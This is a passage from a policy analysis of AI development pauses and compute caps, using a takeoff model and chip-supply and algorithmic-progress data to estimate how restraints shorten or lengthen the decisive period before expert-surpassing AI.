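The threat to restart is also less believable if governments think AI is very dangerous. The values in the main example imply milder dangers than the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If governments believed that estimate, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement would then hold only until month 10.4. Forethought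 has nearly the opposite worry about compute destruction, that a government won't fear AI enough to carry out its threat. A government that is very afraid of AI might find it easier to destroy its rival's chips than to restart its own programme.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, far beyond any of these dates. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 gives a catch-up time of just over one month, so the agreement would last that long only if monitoring cost about a sixth of the assumed price.

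That calculation assumes compute grows about a thousandfold during the pause, but growth under Plan A would be much slower. According to Forethought, the plan's compute grows by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. In a rough calculation using the same equations and the middle of that range, the follower would need a little over seven months to catch up at month 60, which is just enough. An agreement that fails in under two years with fast chip growth could therefore last all five years with slow growth. This is probably the best quantitative argument for limiting chips as well as training, although it fails at the top of the range.

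Unfortunately, Plan A also makes the two countries more evenly matched. It publishes everyone's research and gives China 20 percent of the world's compute by 2040, against 35 percent for the United States, which leaves the follower much less catching up to do. If the two countries were equal and a lead worth a year of full-speed progress were decisive, the agreement would fail at month 12.4 with Gan's growth in compute and at about month 45 with the slower growth. The comparison is loose because Gan's pause begins at the Automated Coder, while Plan A's begins at top-expert AI, which could give a secret programme far more help.

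### Four ways a restraint can end

A sudden repeal would let everyone use the stored-up chips and methods at once. After five years at Gan's growth rate, developers would have about 1,000 times the compute and could do research about 32 times faster. A repeal is at least public, so other governments and companies would have some warning. Destroying compute punishes a country that breaks the deal, but it offers little protection if both governments tire of the deal together, because neither would have much reason to blow up the other's data centres.

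Lifting the restraint gradually makes the jump in compute less abrupt but prolongs the restraint, as Belrose's arithmetic showed. At Gan's rate of growth, releasing the five-year stock over the following ten years would double developers' compute every four months instead of every six. But those ten extra years of restraint would begin when the idle stock is already large and inspectors have the least time to catch a cheat. A restraint that also held back chips would have less to release and could end sooner.

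Evasion would leave the stored-up methods to a small, hidden project. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments can declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Under Gan's square-root rule, a secret project with the other 1 percent would work at a tenth of full speed. It would fall further behind while the open projects kept advancing. During a complete halt it would gain on them, but unless it acquired more chips, five years of its work would equal only about six months at full speed. Evasion is therefore a greater threat to a halt of several decades, as in Plan S, than to a period of slow, open progress.

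A breakout by a major power is the most dangerous ending, because one government gets the whole jump while its rivals are still holding back. That government would have large data centres ready, and under Plan A it could also use all the published methods that the consortium had banned. Even the suspicion of a breakout might cause one, if each government decided to cheat before the others could.

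An early enough restart date removes much of the temptation. A follower can't overtake the leader if the pause will end before it catches up, and in Gan's main example this holds for any pause of up to 12 months. Two governments could agree to stop for a year, resume, and then negotiate another stop. Each restart would release one year's growth in chips instead of five. But later pauses might have to be shorter as compute grew, and every renewal would give either side a chance to quit.

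## How a pause changes the length of the decisive period

If chips keep piling up during a year-long pause, developers get through the remaining work faster afterwards, so the pause adds less than a year to the decisive period. Li Gan's takeoff model, which also produced the catch-up times in the previous section, can be used to calculate how much less. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* derives the answer for a pause of any length at any point in the period.

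### The progress law

Gan puts capability on an index that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that surpasses top experts in nearly everything. The index rises according to

*speed of progress = research productivity of the current AI × (research compute)^0.5*

Research compute is the compute a developer uses to make AI more capable. At full speed, this is half of the developer's total. As in the previous section, total compute doubles every six months, so the growth in compute alone doubles the speed of research each year.

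One reason for an exponent below one is that people and AI systems working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a similar exponent for this "stepping-on-toes" effect.

Research productivity depends on how capable the current AI is, since AI does much of the research. With the same chips, research goes about 3.2 times as fast at the midpoint of the index as at the start of the period, and ten times as fast at the end. The midpoint is a convenient marker for the stage when AI has become much better at research but still has much room to improve. Nobody could locate it on a benchmark.

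Gan sets one remaining constant so that the whole period takes 18 months at full speed. By the end, progress is 28 times as fast as at the start, a factor of 2.8 from chips multiplied by 10 from better AI. Because of this acceleration, the developer needs 15.1 months to cover the first half of the path and only 2.9 months to cover the second.

### Deriving the pause formula

Counting research work instead of months makes the effect of a pause easier to work out. In Gan's model, each step up the index takes a fixed amount of work, no matter when the developer does it. Steps near the top take less work because more productive AI is doing them. The first half of the index takes about 76 percent of the total work.

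Suppose a developer at full speed does one unit of work a month at the start. Its speed, before counting better AI, doubles every year, so in month *t* it does 2^(*t*/12) units a month. Adding up all the months so far gives a total that is proportional to

*2^(t/12) − 1*

Now suppose the developer pauses at month *z* for *d* months. It misses all the work it would have done between month *z* and month *z* + *d*. On the same scale, the missing work is

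*C = 2^((z + d)/12) − 2^(z/12)*

The developer has to make up this work before it can reach any later milestone. If it would have reached a milestone at month *t* without the pause, it now reaches it at month *p*, where

*2^(p/12) = 2^(t/12) + C*

or, solving for the new date,

*p = 12 × log₂(2^(t/12) + C)*

With a 12-month pause at the very start, the missing work *C* is 2 − 1 = 1. Without the pause, the period would end at month 18, and 2^(18/12) is 2.83. Adding 1 gives 3.83, so the period ends at month 12 × log₂(3.83) = 23.2. Since the developer was paused until month 12, the climb from the Automated Coder to the top takes 11.2 months instead of 18. *Agreements Have a Clock* also gives 11.2 months as the time a secret full-speed programme needs to complete the whole climb if it starts a year into a pause.

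The formula no longer includes productivity, so the new dates are correct whether AI becomes ten or a hundred times as productive during the period. This holds as long as productivity depends only on how capable the AI is and the period still takes 18 months at full speed.

### What different restraints do

The table shows several cases calculated with Gan's settings. The first three rows come from the pause formula, and the rest come from the same progress law.

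| Restraint | Period ends (month) | Months spent climbing | Months at or above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 18.0 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| 12-month pause at the start | 23.2 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| 12-month pause at the midpoint | 28.6 | 16.6 | 13.5, of which 1.5 climbing |
| 12-month pause at the start, with compute frozen as well | 30.0 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| 12-month pause at the start, then 12.5 percent of compute for capability research | 30.0 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
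| Research share cut from 50 to 7.7 percent throughout | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3.8 |
| Research done only with AI at least 21 months old | 30.1 | 30.1 | 7.6 |

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by 5.2 months, because the climb after the pause is 6.8 months shorter. Critics of early pauses worry about this effect, and it is large in the model. But most of the reduction is in the lower half of the index. The climb to the midpoint shrinks from 15.1 months to 9.1, while the second half shrinks only from 2.9 months to 2.1. On the day the pause ends, the developer works twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability without the pause. By the end of the period it works only 35 percent faster, because a developer that never paused would also have accumulated many more chips by then.

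The pause therefore gives people six more months before AI reaches the midpoint and 0.8 fewer months after it. Considering only preparedness, the pause does harm only if a month after the midpoint is worth more than about 7.4 months before it. That could hold, since the strongest models appear only in those last few months, but the condition is harder to meet than the loss of 6.8 months suggests.

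By contrast, a pause at the midpoint delays the end by 10.6 months, so little of the time is lost, and people spend 13.5 months with AI at or above the midpoint instead of 2.9. This is what supporters of late restraint want. But once the pause ends, the developer goes from the midpoint to the top in about six weeks. That may be fine if researchers can learn what they need from AI at the midpoint, but if the important dangers only show up in stronger AI, they have half as long to find them as they would have had with no pause.

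Splitting the pause would help with this. If the developer pauses for six months at the midpoint and for another six at three-quarters of the index, the period ends at month 29.0. People spend half of the paused time with considerably stronger AI. The final quarter still takes only about two weeks, compared with a month at full speed.

### Preventing the faster climb

If chips stop accumulating during a one-year pause, the developer restarts where it left off and reaches every later milestone a year late, whenever the pause occurs. A pause at the midpoint would give people 14.9 months at or above that level, consisting of the 12-month pause and the 2.9 months of progress that would have happened without it.

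A partial freeze shortens the period less than a full freeze does. If compute doubles instead of quadrupling during a one-year pause at the start, then returns to its usual growth, the climb takes 14.4 months. The developer loses 3.6 months of the period, compared with 6.8 under a full freeze.

Governments could also let the chips accumulate but limit how developers use them afterwards. Gan shows that after a year's pause, a developer with four times the compute can follow the original full-speed path by using an eighth of that compute for capability research instead of half. The rest is available for safety research or customers. If a government capped capability research at that share, the pause would delay the end by a full year, just as it would if compute had been frozen. The slightly looser 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose would do nearly as well. If it applied from the end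 of the pause, the climb would take 17 months.

This becomes much harder after a long pause. Compute grows about a thousandfold in five years, so the matching share falls from 50 percent to about 0.05 percent. A company that moved just 1 percent of its chips into capability research would be using 20 times its allowance, and an auditor might easily miss it.

### Slowing down without stopping

A permanent cut in the research share from 50 to 7.7 percent ends the period at month 30, the same as a one-year pause with frozen compute, but 11.1 of the 12 added months come before the midpoint and only 0.9 after it. The cut makes research about 2.5 times slower at any given date. The developer reaches the upper half much later, though, when it has far more chips, and these offset most of the cut. This quantifies the AI Futures Project's complaint that a constant share adds most of its time at low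 levels of capability.

Requiring developers to do research with old AI slows them more when progress is fast, so it works better late in the period. A 21-month lag in the AI they use also delays the end by about a year, adding about 7.4 months before the midpoint and 4.7 after it. In the same model, the project's example of a nine-month lag would end the period at month 25.6 and double the second half to 6.0 months.

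Unlike a pause at the midpoint, a lag doesn't require a government to tell when the midpoint has arrived, but it does require someone to check which AI every research team is using.

### Pausing before the decisive period

Many arguments about early restraint concern a pause well before the Automated Coder. Gan does not simulate such a pause, but the formula can give a rough idea of its effect if compute grew at the same rate and research followed the same square-root rule in the years beforehand. A pause that starts before the period has a negative *z*.

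If developers stop for 12 months, beginning a year before they would have reached the Automated Coder, the missing work *C* is 0.5, half as much as for a pause at the start of the period. The Automated Coder arrives 7.0 months late, and the decisive period lasts 13.8 months instead of 18. If the same pause begins three years before that date, *C* is only 0.125. The Automated Coder arrives 2.0 months late, and the period shortens by 1.3 months.

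An earlier pause therefore shortens the decisive period less, but it also delays the start of that period less. If the pause comes three years earlier, developers have so few chips that they soon make up the research they missed. On this calculation, a brief pause in 2023 would hardly have changed when the decisive period starts or how long it lasts. Its supporters would have gained little time, and the rush that critics feared would mostly have been over before the dangerous stage began.

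The calculation covers only how a pause delays research. A pause might also change which companies are in the lead, set a precedent or give governments time to pass laws. The calculation also assumes that work missed in a paused year is as easy to do later as any other work, so it probably understates the delay if people leave the field.

### Longer pauses and different takeoffs

The climb gets shorter as the pause gets longer. It takes 14.4 months after a six-month pause at the start, 11.2 after a one-year pause, and 6.5 after a two-year pause. The climb can't shorten by more than 18 months, because that is how long it would take without a pause. A long pause therefore still delays the end of the climb by most of the pause's length. A five-year pause would delay it by 43 months.

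The climb after those five years would take 29 days, with about a week for the second half. This is hard to believe, since each new generation of models would probably still take months, and Gan's progress law sets no minimum time for training runs or experiments. The law is more trustworthy for pauses of a year or so, after which research is twice as fast, than for pauses after which it is 32 times as fast. Even if the climb took several months, it would still be much shorter than 18 months.

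The 18-month figure is a scenario input from the AI Futures Project, whose published forecasts for the same period have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the period would take nine months at full speed, a year's pause at the start delays its end by 8.1 months and leaves 5.1 months after the pause. If it would take 36 months, the same pause delays the end by 2.0 months and leaves 26 months.

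A pause at the start gains the most time when takeoff is fast, which is also when people most need the time. When takeoff is slow, developers have years to make up the work they missed, using a growing stock of chips. In that case, a pause later in the period would delay its end by more than a pause at the start.

Slow cases can look different from Gan's smooth climb. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first automates coding and then must develop research taste, or skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. In some simulations, AI reaches superintelligence within months of matching the best human researcher. In others, progress stalls until developers get more compute. A pause during such a stall might barely delay progress, since developers would have been waiting for chips anyway.

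### A higher or lower exponent

The exponent determines how much the extra chips speed up research. At zero, more compute doesn't speed up research, so a pause causes no compression. At one, research speeds up in proportion to compute. The next table repeats the one-year pauses with different exponents, resetting the constant each time so that full speed still takes 18 months. All times are in months.

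| Exponent | Second half at full speed | Whole climb after a pause at the start | Second half after a pause at the start | Climb left after a pause at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 (Gan) | 2.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

With an exponent of 1, a pause at the start delays the end by only 2.8 months, and a developer that pauses at the midpoint finishes the climb in less than three weeks. With an exponent of 0.25, a pause at the start delays the end by 7.6 months. The effect has the same direction for every exponent above zero, but its size varies a lot.

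Nobody has a good measurement of the exponent for AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses educated guesses that imply a compute exponent between 0.52 and 0.88. With Gan's other settings, the climb after a pause at the start would take between 11.1 and 9.2 months.

But METR also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, while Gan assumes fourfold growth. Slower growth has the same effect as a lower exponent, because the formula uses only the product of the exponent and the growth rate. If both of METR's assumptions replace Gan's, the climb takes between 10.5 and 12.4 months, compared with Gan's 11.2. This mildly supports Gan's result, although METR's calculation covers only when AI will automate AI research, not the takeoff afterwards.

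A single exponent may also be too simple. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can replace research compute with thinking by people or AI. In the paper's baseline estimate, the two are strong substitutes. When the estimate accounts for frontier experiments needing ever more compute, the two are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

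If chips and research labour are complements, the value of chips stored up during a pause depends on what was scarce before it. The extra chips would help a lot if researchers had been waiting to run experiments, but hardly at all if the developer had been short of good ideas. The AI Futures Project expects experiment compute to become the bottleneck as AI takes over coding. That would make stored-up chips more valuable in the decisive period than they are now, which would be a reason to use a higher exponent.

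### Where the calculation could mislead

Gan assumes compute grows the same way whether developers are racing, pausing or working under a cap. If a pause reduced demand for chips, the climb afterwards would be slower than the table shows. Gan also notes that a company held to a small research share might buy more chips to restore its speed, which would make the limit less effective.

Another simplification probably makes Gan's law understate how quickly AI would improve right after a pause. In the law, extra compute speeds up research but doesn't directly make AI more capable, so a developer resumes at exactly the capability it had when it paused. A real developer could immediately train a larger model on its new chips. METR's calculation allows for this by measuring the best AI by its effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency.

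At METR's rates for early 2026, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If a one-year pause stopped all work on software while chips kept accumulating, the developer's next full-size training run could use 2.6 times as much effective compute, an increase that normally takes about four and a half months. If the pause began just below a dangerous level of capability, that single run could therefore exceed the level, even if research after the pause is no faster than Gan expects.

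The biggest gap in Gan's formula is that it can't represent restraints that cover only some kinds of research. Gan treats capability research as a single quantity, so a pause stops the search for better methods along with the training of larger models. Many real proposals would only cap large training runs, which could leave an algorithmic overhang as well as a hardware overhang.

Other models do separate the two. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes progress in efficiency, *A*, meaning how much work AI does with a given amount of compute, as

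*rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)*

Here *C* is the compute that developers put into AI research, δ sets the overall pace, λ adjusts for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A cap on the largest training runs doesn't necessarily stop this process, because *C* can consist of many small experiments. *A* keeps rising while the cap lasts, and its growth speeds up further research.

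Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the opposite extreme from a hardware overhang, in which compute stays constant and AI improves only its own software. It also assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, if a cap on training left all software research running, the stored-up methods could add about as much to the jump as the stored-up chips.

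## Whether hardware keeps growing while AI is held back

Li Gan's model assumes that a developer's compute quadruples every year, even during a pause. OpenAI's compute did grow about that fast in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The world's supply grows more slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that new computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's compute grew faster because it took a growing share of the world's chips, which it can't do indefinitely. At 2.5-fold a year, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold during a five-year pause, compared with a thousandfold in Gan's model. Even the hundredfold estimate assumes that the pause doesn't reduce chip purchases.

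### Who would still buy chips

The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems for adverts and social media, and AI for fields like biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic together added compute equivalent to about 2.3 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, according to year-end estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That was roughly a fifth of what the world added, so most of the demand would have remained if both companies had stopped buying. Their share has probably risen since, because both have been growing faster than the industry. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's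 *Our latest work*.

A developer that stopped training large models would still need most of its chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for serving customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. If the 10 percent still held in 2025, a ban on final training runs would have freed only about 5 percent of OpenAI's compute.

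In the first half of 2026, nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went to research, training and everything else besides serving customers. The total was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), of which serving customers cost $2.4 billion (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). A halt to all capability research would therefore leave Anthropic with far more spare chips than a cap on training runs would.

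If some buyers stopped ordering AI chips, others would probably take up the manufacturing capacity. In March 2026, uncertainty over American export rules stalled Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), Nvidia moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered, so the factories stayed busy. In late 2025, the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, said that demand was about three times what it could produce. Some of that demand may be inflated, since customers who fear a shortage sometimes order twice, but orders could still fall a long way before production did.

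Owners also have little reason to switch off chips they already have. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Once the owner has spent the $38 billion, renting the chips out cheaply is better than leaving them idle.

Contracts have a similar effect on companies that rent. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and Kahn notes that it owes much of this regardless of how much it uses. But its customers can often cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. If a pause ended Anthropic's growth, the company might not be able to pay for all the chips. The data centres would still exist, and other companies could rent them. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI.

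### Factories respond slowly

A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so a pause would barely affect supply at first. Factories already under construction would open, and companies would install chips they had ordered before the pause.

After that, expectations matter more. Chipmakers overbuilt after the pandemic and lost money, and CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the boom that followed ChatGPT. This supports the argument that a pause would weaken hardware supply, but only after several years. The large cloud companies might cut back sooner. Their capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth in spending depends partly on lenders, who could lose confidence in weeks.

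A fall in AI orders would hurt some parts of the supply chain more than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor production. During a pause, phone makers would keep paying for better processor factories, but nobody outside AI would buy much high-bandwidth memory, which makes up 63 percent of the component cost of an AI chip.

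Memory is already scarce. Some prices for ordinary computer memory rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. If memory makers cancelled new production lines during a long pause, they would need years to replace them.

### How much would pile up

If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old. Factories could therefore roughly double the stock in a year even if spending on chips stopped rising.

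The table compares different spending patterns during the previous section's pause at the Automated Coder. It assumes that computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, that each developer keeps its share of the world's compute during the pause, and that compute returns to Gan's rate of growth afterwards. The last two columns show how many months a developer needs after the pause to reach AI that surpasses top experts in nearly everything, compared with 18 months if nobody pauses.

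| Spending on chips during the pause | Compute after 1 year | Compute after 5 years | Climb after a 1-year pause | Climb after a 5-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for Gan's fourfold growth | 4 times | 1,024 times | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Grows on the 2.5-fold trend | 2.5 times | 98 times | 13.3 | 2.9 |
| Stays flat | 2.1 times | 11 times | 14.2 | 7.6 |
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 1.5 times | 6 times | 15.7 | 9.7 |
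| Stops completely | No change | No change | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Even if weaker demand halves spending overnight, the climb after a one-year pause is only 2.4 months longer than on the trend. After a five-year pause, the same fall in spending makes the climb more than three times as long as on the trend. The table does not account for chips wearing out, so its five-year figures for flat and halved spending somewhat overstate compute and understate the length of the climb.

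### Caps that leave customers alone

If training runs were capped, chip spending would probably land somewhere between staying flat and growing at its current rate. Demand for existing models exceeds what companies can serve, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending doesn't buy companies enough compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A company could sell much of this capacity without training anything new.

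A long cap might still cut the revenue that pays for new chips. Models that anyone can download were only about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the cap kept the leading companies from advancing while developers of downloadable models caught up, customers could get similar AI more cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have less money for chips, although cloud companies would still need chips to run the downloadable models.

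A rule that moves compute from research to customers protects revenue better. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, customers get 51 percent of a company's compute instead of 19 percent. The company couldn't sell 2.7 times as much at the same price, but it might have plenty of room to charge less. Anthropic, for example, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from models that cost $2.4 billion to run. A company under such a rule would spend less on research and earn more from customers, so it could buy more chips and switch compute back to research when the rule ended. This rule probably stores up more usable compute than the other restraints compared here.

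The extra chips also weaken the rule while it is in force. Suppose a company has to cut capability research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute. If its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, after 19 months it will be using as much compute for that research as it did before the rule. If its compute quadruples every year, this takes about 13 months. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute wouldn't have this problem, but the company would have just as many chips to move into research when the limit ended.

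### Limits on chips and electricity

Limits on producing chips or powering data centres leave much less room for a sudden jump in AI progress when the limits end, because nobody can quickly make up for a factory that was never built. One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* preferred a pause on chip factories for this reason, arguing that the industry could not make up for a five-year delay to a large factory as it could for lost work on software.

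Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Inspectors would check declared sites, account for chips and memory, and make short-notice visits, as nuclear inspectors do. Data centres of a gigawatt or more are easy to find because they are visible to satellites and give off a lot of heat. The post argues that even a crude limit would delay AI considerably, since AI that improves itself needs a huge amount of additional computing capacity. That is uncertain, because developers could also improve their methods on the chips they already have.

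A limit on gigawatts also doesn't fully limit compute. The computation a leading chip does per watt doubles about every 2.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. After five years, owners who replaced every chip could get about 3.6 times as much compute from the same electricity. They might also build many sites just below the gigawatt threshold. The proposal would let other countries build more data centres for their own people, and American developers, who already rent most of their compute, might rent some of it there. An agreement would therefore need to count chips and smaller sites as well.

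The local American votes of November 2026 to restrict data centres work similarly but are much narrower in scope. A company that can't build in one town can look for another. CNAS judged in May 2026 that chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new compute, so losing a few sites may not reduce the total. If the votes spread until sites became scarcer than chips, some chips might sit in warehouses waiting for electricity, but companies would more probably order fewer. CNAS notes that a company that expects to run short of power buys chips less aggressively, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand.

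### Better chips that nobody has made

Hardware designers could keep working while production was frozen, which would leave a different kind of overhang. At the current rate, five years of better designs would give four times as much computing power per dollar. If factories then resumed at their old level of spending, the world's compute would grow about 4.7-fold in the first year, instead of the usual 2.5-fold.

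This is faster than normal growth, but it would be spread over a year, whereas installed chips are available immediately. It is also close to the most that could happen, because it would require companies to pay for five years of design without selling anything, factories to keep their staff, and memory to improve without its main customers. A ban on production alone would still be safer if the factories restarted gradually.

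### How quickly compute could return to research

Developers already move chips between customers and research when they need to. In March 2025, when a new image generator brought ChatGPT 100 million sign-ups in a week, OpenAI borrowed compute from its researchers to keep up, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* in the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha. When a restraint ended, developers would need to move chips the other way, from customers to research. This should be easier for Anthropic, which has spent years building software that assigns work across chips from four designers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

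Experiments could probably start on some of these chips within days, and most of the planned switch could be finished within a month or two. Chips that had been delivered but not installed would take a few weeks to three months to install, judging by the installation times of the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about six weeks to six months between a chip's sale and its first use.

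A developer could not move all of its compute from serving customers to research and training. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the developers may not control. Epoch AI estimates that counting this capacity changes a developer's total by about 10 to 25 percent. Dropping customers would also reduce a developer's income, and Anthropic is trying to sign more of them to multi-year contracts. A very large training run needs thousands of chips that can work closely together, and the chips serving customers may be in the wrong places. Research could speed up within weeks of the restraint ending, but the first much larger model would probably take several months.

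## Whether algorithms keep improving when compute is held back

When a restraint ends, a developer could use any better algorithms found in the meantime, as well as idle chips. The size of this algorithmic overhang depends on whether methods keep improving when researchers have less compute to find and test them.

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much the compute needed for a fixed result falls. If a benchmark score took 10^25 calculations of training in 2025 and takes 2 × 10^24 in 2026, methods have become five times more efficient in a year. Barnett gives a range of published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 after about two years at the low end of that range, or after less than seven months at the high end.

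### Why the estimates differ so much

Developers rarely publish tests of old and new methods on the same compute, so outsiders have to infer the rate from models that differ in size, data and methods all at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that

*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

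where *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute and *b* is the quality of its methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wanted the same improvement from compute alone would have needed e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much compute each year.

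The figure of six depends heavily on *k*, which comes from three families of four Llama models each. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family about 20×. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to drop it.

The central estimate is that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if training runs stopped growing. The strongest models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so a cap on training compute would seem to leave slightly more than half of progress intact. This assumes that the methods would have arrived without the growth in compute that accompanied them.

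Algorithms could plausibly keep improving when compute is held back, because researchers might look harder for efficiencies they neglected when chips were plentiful. It is also plausible that new methods come mostly from large experiments and would stop appearing without them.

### What researchers could have found on eight chips

Barnett's earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and the same is true of a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine improvements took almost no computation to develop, often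 because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these nine still needed a lot of chips for a short test.

The figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model, which makes the caps look less restrictive than they would be. But researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner, which would have reduced its effect. The study also covers only pretraining, and developers have since made much of their progress in later stages of training.

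Among projects that used a significant amount of computation, use grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median project in 2028 will use 10^24 calculations, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A fixed cap would then exclude more of the research every year. But the price of computation fell much more slowly than its use grew, so researchers were also spending more, and it's hard to tell whether their research required the extra spending or they could simply afford it.

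Counting improvements also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. People who expect research to continue under a cap can cite the Transformer, because the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10^19 calculations on one machine with eight chips, each much weaker than an H100.

### Gains that only appear in large models

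An improvement discovered with little compute can still need a lot of compute to yield much benefit. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without the main improvements of the period. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Including estimates for those they didn't test, the total was still less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

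Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these trends gives a gain of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and, for an early version of the Transformer, 352-fold at those of 2023. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation.

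Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. In 2020, researchers published rules for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. The rules were wrong partly because they were based on small models. At 2023 compute levels, correcting the mistake improved training efficiency by a factor of 3.7, according to Gundlach and colleagues. A strict cap on compute might have left the mistake uncorrected for years.

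Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found similarly slow progress at small scale. They trained models using combinations of public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, with at most 10^19 calculations. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They think the main contribution of work on model design was to make much larger training runs possible.

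Some newer gains come from reasoning models, which take more compute to run because they work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time these models arrived. It didn't speed up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained for that kind of test, but some of these gains might be lost if a cap also limited the compute used to run models.

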